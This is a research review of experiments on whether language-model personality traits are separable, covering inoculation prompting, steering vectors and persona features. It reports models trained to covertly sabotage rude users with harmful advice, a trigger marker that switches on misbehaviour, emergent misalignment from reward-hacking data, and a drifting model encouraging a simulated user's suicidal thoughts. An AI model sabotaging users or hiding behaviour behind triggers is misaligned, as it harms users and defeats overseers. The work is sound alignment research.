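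In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Without those 100 stories, the rate with rude users was below 1 per cent. The Assistant had learned to sabotage some rude users but otherwise stayed helpful.

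In the main experiment, when characters were told not to do something, helpful ones started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also trained versions with the animals swapped, in case bees were easier to learn. On average, the Assistant copied the helpful character's quirk in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 per cent. When a polite person asking for help replaced the dismissive character, the Assistant copied the helpful character's quirk in about 30 per cent of conversations and the polite person's in about 20 per cent.

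The researchers then gave the same trained models a system prompt asking for a dismissive manner, and the dismissive character's quirk became the more common one. Training had evidently taught the models both quirks and tied each to a kind of person. If "talks about bees when told no" were a separate trait, there would be no obvious reason for a change of manner to replace the bees with crows.

The link seems to be a matter of degree. In another version, the rival character was sarcastic, ended replies in French and answered with lists. As the researchers added more of these features to the system prompt, that character's quirk mostly became more common with each addition. This looks more like similarity along several dimensions than a switch between two fixed characters, and someone who believes in separate traits could describe the quirk as a habit that depends on the current levels of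 several other traits.

The Assistant also copied some people more than others without being trained to favour them. In one set of stories, the characters differed only in the university named on a cup or sweatshirt. GPT-4.1 adopted the quirks of people from universities such as Yale and MIT in 49.6 per cent of conversations, against 21.7 per cent for less prestigious universities. Views on moral philosophy transferred too. When graduates of elite universities argued for putting future generations first, the Assistant took that side in 54.8 per cent of its free-form answers. It did so in 21.1 per cent when they argued for people alive today, and in 27.5 per cent when the universities were assigned at random.

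One experiment measured something close to an off-target shift. In its stories, an adviser's body language showed that they liked or disliked spreadsheet work, but they never mentioned it and always helped properly. The table gives the probability that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, chose each type of task afterwards.

| Training stories | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comforting films and books |
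|---|---|---|
| **Adviser likes spreadsheets** | 66% | 61% |
| **Neutral** | 43% | 36% |
| **Adviser dislikes spreadsheets** | 16% | 32% |

Training the model to like spreadsheets also made it like logic puzzles more, even though the training stories contained no puzzles. Training it to dislike spreadsheets lowered its preference for them by 27 points but its preference for puzzles by only 4. The direction of these shifts fits both views, since a preference for analytical work could be one broad trait or part of a familiar type of person. Neither view explains why the liking spread more than the dislike, though the puzzle score started lower and may have had less room to fall.

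*Story Imprinting* points out that these results are also a problem for the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. A third-person story about an office worker isn't direct evidence about who the Assistant is. And no familiar character in pretraining text starts talking about bees when told not to edit a draft, so training must have added this quirk to the Assistant's existing character rather than selected a character that already had it. The refinement version of persona selection allows this, but once training can add an arbitrary quirk without changing a character's other traits, it is less clear why it couldn't add dishonesty in the same way.

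### Learning one trait and leaving the other

The strongest evidence for separable traits comes from inoculation prompting. In this method, a developer wants a model to learn only some of the traits shown in its training examples. The developer trains the model with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted traits, then removes the prompt after training.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to maths questions, written entirely in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards replied in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The examples were otherwise identical, so this is a double dissociation, in which either habit could be suppressed while the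 other remained.

In GPT-4.1, the Spanish instruction also made the model slightly worse at learning to write in capitals. Tan and colleagues say the reason is unclear, and the effect did not appear in a smaller Qwen model.

Tan and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment by training models on insecure code, on cheating at tasks, or on unpopular tastes, with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" added. The models still learned the narrow habit, but misaligned answers to other questions became rare. A short instruction during training can therefore largely break the usual link between insecure code and malice. Wichers and colleagues (2025) worked on the method at the same time with small open models and, as Tan and colleagues summarise it, found that models could learn new abilities without becoming less aligned.

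The suppressed traits can still appear. Tan and colleagues were surprised that a system prompt mentioning only the kind of code the model writes could bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model. They suggest that inoculation may teach a model to show the trait only in certain contexts.

### One marker and eight traits

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to build such a context deliberately. They invented a marker with no prior meaning for the model. Before post-training, they trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents explaining that AIs may behave badly when the marker is present and normally otherwise. Later they fine-tuned the model on harmful advice about money, health and extreme sports, with the marker in the system prompt. Different versions of the advice were in German, capitals, Shakespearean English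 or verse.

Without the marker, the model gave harmful advice in 21 per cent of tests and misbehaved in 17 per cent of tests on other subjects. For a model with the same fine-tuning but no preparatory documents, the rates were 49 and 41 per cent. The writing styles carried over in both models. Restoring the marker sharply increased the misbehaviour but strengthened the styles only a little, so misbehaviour could change without a similar change in style. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well overall.

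O'Brien and colleagues also gave the prepared model TRAIT, the multiple-choice personality test by Lee and colleagues. Adding the marker had these effects:

| Trait | Change when the marker is present |
|---|---|
| **Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy** | from low to near the top of the scale |
| **Agreeableness, conscientiousness** | fall |
| **Extraversion, neuroticism** | rise |
| **Openness** | changes little |

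Each trait except openness moved in the same direction in all five versions of the model (four styles and the original wording). Fine-tuning only on examples about risky advice moved seven traits at once.

On the selection view, the marker brings out a different character, one that seems closer to a reckless charmer than to the film villains in the earlier comparison, who were about as conscientious as the heroes. Extraversion rose as conscientiousness fell, which matches the link between "outgoing" and "careless" in *PERSONA*. The unchanged openness also fits, if reckless people in text are about as curious as everyone else.

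However, a single disposition to give bad advice could produce most of this pattern without any change of character, which would be consistent with the separate-traits view. TRAIT's questions ask for advice, and this model had learned to give bad advice whenever the marker appeared. Picking the worst suggestion each time would raise the three dark traits, lower agreeableness and conscientiousness, and probably raise neuroticism. Extraversion is harder to explain this way, since inviting friends along is not obviously worse advice than going alone, unless the outgoing option also tends to be riskier.

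The preparatory documents are also a problem because they covered deception, self-preservation and sadistic harm as well as risky advice, and linked all of these to the marker. The model had thus been exposed to claims that AIs in this state are manipulative and cruel. A fairer test would give the same questionnaire to a model exposed only to the risky advice, and add a measure of behaviour that doesn't involve advising anyone.

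In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the model for dangerous advice instead of giving it examples to imitate. Without inoculation, misbehaviour rose almost to the maximum both on the trained task and elsewhere. The run was fairly short, so it doesn't show whether bad behaviour would also spread in the much longer runs that worry Bostock.

### Can the selection view explain inoculation?

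Defenders of the character view can explain this. Spanish answers normally suggest a Spanish-speaking character, but after an instruction to speak Spanish they only suggest someone who follows instructions. The instruction doesn't explain the capitals, so training makes the model more likely to play characters who write in capitals. Tan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for misalignment, in which the prompt "explains away" the apparent malice.

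Some tests support the account, which implies that an instruction will protect against an unwanted trait only if it makes that trait expected. Tan and colleagues compared prompts on the insecure code and found that those describing malice or faulty code worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the fault did not. They also taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. Afterwards, "You are Bob" protected against learning Spanish about as well as a direct instruction. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect against capitals, and the account doesn't explain the difference.

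But these successes can be explained without characters. Training changes a model more when its current answers are further from the examples. If a prompt already makes the model speak Spanish, training has little to correct, so whatever produces Spanish in the model changes little. This explanation works equally well if traits are separate, each with its own control, and it also predicts that irrelevant prompts will fail.

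The earlier objection about explaining results after the fact also applies here. The capitals largely survived the Spanish instruction, which a defender of the character view can explain by saying that plenty of English speakers write in capitals. If the instruction had removed the capitals too, the defender could have said that both habits belonged to one character. Both replies are reasonable, so neither outcome would have counted against the view.

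The view becomes testable again if its defenders state in advance how closely two traits are linked in text. Inoculation should then separate weakly linked pairs cleanly and leave more residue with strongly linked ones. Spanish and capitals are a poor test pair because they are barely linked in text. Neither view easily explains the small residue in GPT-4.1.

Warmth and honesty would be a better choice. A developer could train a model on answers that are both warmer and more honest than its usual ones, with the instruction "You are always warm". If only honesty rose once the instruction was removed, training would have separated two traits that occur together in text. If warmth also rose, and by more than the trait named in the instruction did for an unrelated pair trained the same way, that would be hard to explain unless the model had learned a link between warmth and honesty from people.

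## Can one trait be changed inside the network without the others?

Fine-tuning can adjust millions of parameters at once, and nobody can predict which of a model's behaviors it will affect. Steering is a more precise method that leaves the parameters unchanged and adds a chosen direction to the network's internal activity while the model runs. If a model has separate controls for warmth and honesty, steering should be able to change one without changing the other.

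### Making a steering vector

Karny and colleagues scored empathy along a direction that runs from cold answers to warm ones. Adding that direction to the network's activity should make the model more empathetic. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated this procedure in *Persona Vectors*, mainly for three bad traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). *PERSONA* applies it to ten traits, the high and low ends of each of the Big Five.

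The recipe starts with a description of the trait, from which a language model writes five pairs of opposite system prompts and 40 questions. For the trait "consistent", one prompt in a pair asks for established methods and the other for novel ones. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt while the researchers record its internal activity. As with empathy, the vector is the difference between the average activity with the trait (h̄₊) and without it (h̄₋):

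v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

To steer, they add this vector to the activity h at one layer, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

For example, in two dimensions, averages of (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 2) without it give v = (2, −1). Adding v at a strength of 0.5 changes activity of (2, 2) to (3, 1.5). A negative strength weakens the trait. The researchers test the vector on the other half of the questions.

A vector's effect depends heavily on the layer where it is applied. In one Qwen model, the "careless" vector in *PERSONA* raised carelessness to 84 out of 100 at layer 20 but only to 16 at layer 15. With a good layer, a vector can greatly change what the model writes. Blas and colleagues switched vectors while a Llama model was writing an essay about *Finding Nemo*. Under a vector for sadism, the essay described the father fish as a manipulator who enjoyed his son's suffering. After the next switch, it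 returned to friendship and rescue.

However, subtracting averages doesn't isolate a trait. Suppose the instruction to be warm brings out a kind, frank nurse and the instruction to be cold brings out a brusque, evasive clerk. The direction from the clerk to the nurse includes their difference in honesty, so adding it will probably also make the model more honest. This would happen even if the network had a separate control for each trait, because the vector would change both. A change in an untargeted trait from one such vector is therefore weak evidence for the selection view.

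### Persona vectors and the "toxic persona" feature

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on various kinds of bad examples and measured how far each model's activity moved along each of their vectors. Examples meant to teach one trait often strengthened the others too. How strongly a trained model showed a trait correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with movement along that trait's vector, and at 0.34 to 0.86 with movement along the other traits' vectors.

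The vectors therefore carry information about particular traits, but a correlation of 0.86 with the wrong trait means the traits often changed together. Some of this overlap may come from the training examples, since an answer that flatters the user may also invent facts.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this activity as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

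The feature that controls how the model treats users is named after the passages that activate it, which are quotations from villains. This suggests a change of character, but a feature for a general readiness to harm people, with no particular manner or beliefs attached, would be active on the same quotations. Wang and colleagues also found other relevant features, including some for sarcasm, and models trained on different data activated different mixtures of them. Such mixtures fit the uneven profiles that Domingues and colleagues measured better than a single villain would.

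### A map of 275 roles

Researchers can also start from whole characters and look at how they differ. *The Assistant Axis* had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model identified the answers that stayed in role, and the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over those answers to get a vector for the role.

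In a principal component analysis of the role vectors, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. The network's activity has thousands of dimensions, so the roles differ in far fewer ways than they could. But if they differed only on a scale from good to bad, one component would have been enough.

The first component was much the same in all three models. It runs from fantastical characters such as a ghost, a bard and a leviathan to roles such as an evaluator, a reviewer and a consultant. The default Assistant sits almost at the consultant's end, but is nearer the middle on the other leading components. The researchers therefore defined an Assistant Axis directly, as the Assistant's average activity minus the average for fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model (directions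 at right angles would give 0).

The later components were less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ranges from collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, to individuals, such as a teenager. In Gemma, it ranges from informal roles to systematic ones.

Steering a model away from the Assistant along this axis made it more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Steering it further often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The same drift can happen without steering, especially when users are distressed or ask the model to reflect on its own nature. In one conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activity within its normal range on the axis prevented this, and across many tests it reduced harmful answers without reducing ability.

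One direction affects identity, style and harmfulness together, as the selection view would predict. But the axis contains every average difference between the Assistant and the roles, so moving along it was bound to change several traits. The result doesn't rule out that a more precise vector could change one of those traits without the others.

The map supports a modest conclusion, that characters occupy a space of few dimensions in which one axis dominates. Either view could accept that.

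The dominant axis also depends on the list of roles, which the researchers developed with Claude Sonnet 4. If roles varied on two unrelated scales, with a variance of 4 from ordinary to fantastical and 1 from kind to cruel, the first component would be the fantastical scale, with 80 per cent of the variance. Replacing most of the fantastical roles, such as ghosts, with nurses and gangsters could reverse the two variances. Kindness would then become the dominant axis without any change to the model.

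How the researchers sorted the answers may have strengthened the Assistant Axis further. Many roles contributed two vectors, one from answers in which the model fully took on the character and one from answers in which it still called itself an AI. Some of the variation between vectors therefore reflects how far the model had departed from the Assistant. But the axis is unlikely to be only a product of the role list, because repeating the analysis with 240 traits gave a similar first component, which ran from traits such as "calm" and "methodical" to ones such as "flippant" and "bitter".

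The researchers also found nearly identical components in the base version of Gemma, which suggests that the map comes from pretraining. However, the base model only read answers that the tuned version had written. The result shows that the base model distinguishes characters in much the same way as the tuned version, but not that it would choose among them similarly when writing its own answers.

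### Why angles between directions prove little

The angle between the directions for two traits measures only how similar the two vectors are. Their effects depend on how the rest of the network processes them, so a right angle doesn't show that the traits are independent, although many studies treat it as a sign that they are.

For a small push, the change in the score for trait j when a tester adds the vector for trait i is approximately:

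Δs_j ≈ α (g_j · v_i)

Here g_j is the direction in which the score for trait j rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. The off-target shift therefore depends on the angle between v_i and g_j. The angle between the two steering vectors, v_i and v_j, does not appear in the formula.

The angle between two trait vectors can be misleading, because vectors at right angles can still affect the same trait. Suppose the warmth vector is (1, 0) and the honesty vector is (0, 1). If honesty rises fastest along g = (0.5, 1), the honesty vector raises honesty by 1 per unit of strength, but the warmth vector also raises it by 0.5.

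Two trait vectors can overlap even when only one of them affects honesty. Suppose the warmth vector is (1, 0) and the honesty vector is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. If honesty rises fastest along g = (0, 1), adding the honesty vector raises honesty by 0.8, while adding the warmth vector doesn't change it.

Noise also makes estimated trait vectors look closer to perpendicular than they are. Two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. If half of each vector's squared length is noise, a true similarity of 0.60 will appear as 0.30. A study with poorly estimated vectors can therefore report that related traits are nearly independent.

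A direction that predicts a trait may even fail to control it. Blas and colleagues made some vectors from models' activity as they answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a statement described them, and others from their activity as they made the statement themselves. Classifiers separated the two ends of a trait perfectly in every case with the yes-or-no activity, probably because they had learned to recognise the word "Yes", but in only 0.6 per cent of cases with the statement activity. When the researchers compared six kinds of vector for steering, however, the vector averaged from the statements had the strongest effect on open questions in 89.5 per cent of comparisons, against 1.2 per cent for the one averaged from the yes-or-no answers.

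### Nervous, careless and inventive

*PERSONA* shows that steering with one trait's vector can affect a second trait much less than the similarity between their vectors suggests. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine similarity of 0.60. At a strength of 2, the nervous vector raised nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100 and carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2. Carelessness therefore rose by 15.4 points, 18 per cent as much as nervousness.

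Adding twice the nervous vector brought carelessness to only 18.2, much less than the overlap between the nervous and careless vectors would suggest. If the two have the same length, twice the nervous vector contains 1.2 times the careless vector, and adding the careless vector just once raised carelessness to 83.8. Either the part that the two vectors share isn't what makes the model careless, or the rest of the nervous vector counteracts it.

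The study didn't measure how much more careless nervous characters in text are than other characters, so it is unclear whether 18 per cent is a lot. The share also varied with strength, and was 24 per cent at a strength of 1.

A further test combined the nervous vector with one for inventiveness. The table gives the scores at a strength of 1.

| Vector added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
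| **None** | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| **Inventive** | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| **Nervous** | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| **Both** | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Each vector changed its own trait and left the other almost unchanged. This double dissociation rules out a single variable controlling both traits. The judge's scores are fairly trustworthy, since they correlated at 0.91 with the ratings of three human experts on a sample of 200 answers.

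This result doesn't rule out that the model is choosing among many characters, because text contains both calm and nervous inventors. Carelessness was the only other trait scored, so the test can't show whether the inventive vector also added an inventor's other habits. A harder test would use two traits that usually go together in text.

*PERSONA* also reports that the vector for compassion left extraversion almost unchanged. Across the range of strengths, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4 and extraversion from 84.2 to 86.1. But agreeableness started near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. The rise in extraversion was 15 per cent of the rise in agreeableness, not much less than the share for carelessness. The rise at any one layer could be chance, though extraversion rose slightly at all five layers tested.

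### Five agent traits on one axis?

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, got a very different result. Yap steered a Qwen model working as an agent on 50 tasks, in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Yap used vectors for five traits and scored the agent by simply counting its actions. The table shows how far each vector moved each score, in standard deviations.

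| Score | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Persistence vector | Risk-taking vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| **Tool use** | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| **Persistence** | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| **Risk-taking** | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| **Deference** | −0.94 | −0.68 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.52 |

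Every vector, even the one for deference, raised the agent's autonomy and lowered its deference, and none changed its own trait more than all the others. Yap concludes that the five traits mostly lie on one axis of agency, which runs from asking the user to acting alone.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. An agent counted as autonomous if it never asked the user anything and as deferential if it asked at least once, so the first and last rows are the same measurement with opposite signs. The other scores also depend partly on this measurement, because a run lasted at most five turns and asking fewer questions left more turns for other tools.

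An agent that did nothing also counted as autonomous. The agent used no tools in 38 per cent of runs without steering, and in 70 per cent with the risk-taking vector in its best condition. Much of that vector's large effect on autonomy may therefore come from the agent doing nothing more often.

The table also contains more than one pattern, so a single axis can't describe it. The vectors for autonomy, tool use and deference made the agent use more tools. Those for persistence and risk-taking mainly stopped it asking questions, hardly increased tool use, and shortened the runs. The agent's choice of tools also differed between vectors. With the autonomy vector, 48 per cent of tool calls ran code, while with a stronger dose of the tool-use vector, 88 per cent searched the web.

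The study is better evidence on whether vectors at right angles have separate effects. The five vectors were almost at right angles to each other, with no cosine similarity above 0.09, yet their effects overlapped heavily. Most of them act at different layers, which makes their angles hard to compare. But the tool-use and risk-taking vectors act at the same layer, and both made the agent ask the user fewer questions. Adding any large vector might have disrupted the agent enough to do this, so the experiment should also include random vectors of the same length.

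When a vector is applied may also matter. Yap's autonomy vector had no detectable effect when applied only while the model was writing, but it worked when also applied while the model read the task. Blas and colleagues, however, changed their models a great deal by steering them only while they wrote. If a vector doesn't change honesty, a tester should therefore check whether it was applied too late to do so.

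### Does making the directions orthogonal help?

If overlapping vectors cause off-target shifts, one remedy is to find or make vectors that don't overlap. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They used regression to find the directions in the model's activity that best predicted the five scores. These directions were nearly orthogonal and also distinguished adjectives typical of high and low levels of each trait.

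The vectors gave only weak control over the traits. When the model had to choose five of ten statements about itself, the extraversion vector could move its choices from introverted to extraverted. The vector made little visible difference in open-ended answers, and it had no effect when the prompt described an extravert. Because it barely changed extraversion in ordinary text, its effects on the other four traits could provide little evidence about whether traits are separate.

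On the selection view, the prompt dominated because the description had already fixed the character. But the push was also small, since the model wrote nonsense at higher strengths, and a written instruction may have influenced the model more.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, found that their trait vectors overlapped. They made each vector by subtracting average activity for low levels of the trait from average activity for high levels. The cosine similarity was 0.68 between extraversion and openness, and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. They report, without figures, that steering became substantially weaker when they forced all five vectors to be orthogonal, so they separated only the pairs that overlapped most.

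The shared part may produce much of the vector's effect, as it would if several traits depended on one choice of character. A simpler explanation is that removing the shared part shortens the vector. With a similarity of 0.68, taking the extraversion direction out of the openness vector leaves only 73 per cent of its length. Bhandari and colleagues also suggest that the altered vectors may push the network's activity outside its normal range, where the model responds less well.

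They also report that three components account for 93 to 96 per cent of the variation among the five vectors, and describe personality as a shared space of few dimensions. This percentage is less striking than it sounds, because even five orthogonal vectors of equal length would have 75 per cent of their variation in three components once the analysis had subtracted their average.

In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) tried to change several traits at once, and got better results by training the vectors to work together than by forcing them apart. They found the first vector in the usual way, then trained each later one partly on activity that the earlier vectors had already shifted by random amounts, so each new vector had to work whatever the settings of the earlier ones.

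They tested the method on Llama 3 8B by raising extraversion and neuroticism while lowering agreeableness. The table gives trait scores from 1 to 5 and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is by a language model's estimate. Perplexity tends to rise as text becomes garbled.

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
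| **Vectors trained separately** | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| **Vectors trained in sequence** | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The vectors trained separately barely changed the traits and badly damaged the text, while those trained in sequence moved all three traits by at least 0.7 points. Sequential training probably helped because each vector was trained under the conditions in which it would be used. It also made the vectors more nearly orthogonal, but that probably wasn't what helped, since forced orthogonality weakened steering in the other study.

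This is evidence that a model can combine several trait settings, but not that the settings are separate. Hoppe and colleagues tried to change all three traits at once, so they could not see what each vector did to the traits it wasn't meant to change. Their target also resembles a familiar type, the sociable hothead. Producing a warm, calm liar by the same method would be better evidence for separate settings. The scores come from the model's descriptions of itself rather than its behaviour, which is a further limitation.

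### An experiment that would meet the test

A convincing double dissociation needs two traits that usually occur together in text, such as warmth and honesty, and vectors that don't mix them from the start. The tester can arrange this by prompting for all four combinations: warm and honest (WH), warm and dishonest (WD), cold and honest (CH), and cold and dishonest (CD). The warmth vector is then:

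v_warm = ½ [(h̄_WH − h̄_CH) + (h̄_WD − h̄_CD)]

Each difference compares two requests with the same level of honesty, so the instructions no longer link the traits in the vector. The honesty vector uses the other two comparisons, WH with WD and CH with CD. If the model plays a warm liar as fairly honest, some of the link will return, and the tester should score the answers to see how much.

The tester then measures what each vector does to both traits. Suppose the warmth vector raises warmth by 20 points and honesty by 8, while the honesty vector raises honesty by 20 and warmth by 8. Subtracting 0.4 of the honesty vector from the warmth vector should cancel the change in honesty (8 − 0.4 × 20 = 0) and leave a 16.8-point increase in warmth. This assumes that the vectors' effects add, as they did for nervousness and inventiveness.

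The correction would fail if a single control set both traits, because the two vectors would then change the scores in the same proportion. For example, if the warmth vector changed warmth by 20 and honesty by 8, the honesty vector might change them by 50 and 20. Subtracting 40% of the honesty vector would cancel the change in honesty, but it would also cancel the change in warmth. An off-target shift is therefore compatible with separate controls as long as the two vectors change the scores in different proportions.

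The corrected vectors still have to pass several checks:

- They should work on new situations, with behaviour rather than self-description as the score.
- Both traits should start near the middle of their scales. Compassion already scored 91 out of 100 in *PERSONA* before any steering.
- Random vectors of the same length should not produce the same changes.
- Bystander traits, including those typical of a warm liar, should stay put.

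The first three checks test whether a single hidden variable controls both traits, and the fourth tests whether the model has only switched to a different character. None of the steering studies above ran all of these checks on a pair of traits that are closely linked in text.

The tester should also record how much steering each combination of traits needs and at what point the text starts to break down. If traits are separate, making the model warmer and less honest should take about as much steering as making it warmer and more honest, after adjusting for how easily each trait moves in each direction. The selection view predicts that the rarer combination will need more steering, or that the text will become garbled before the model reaches that combination.
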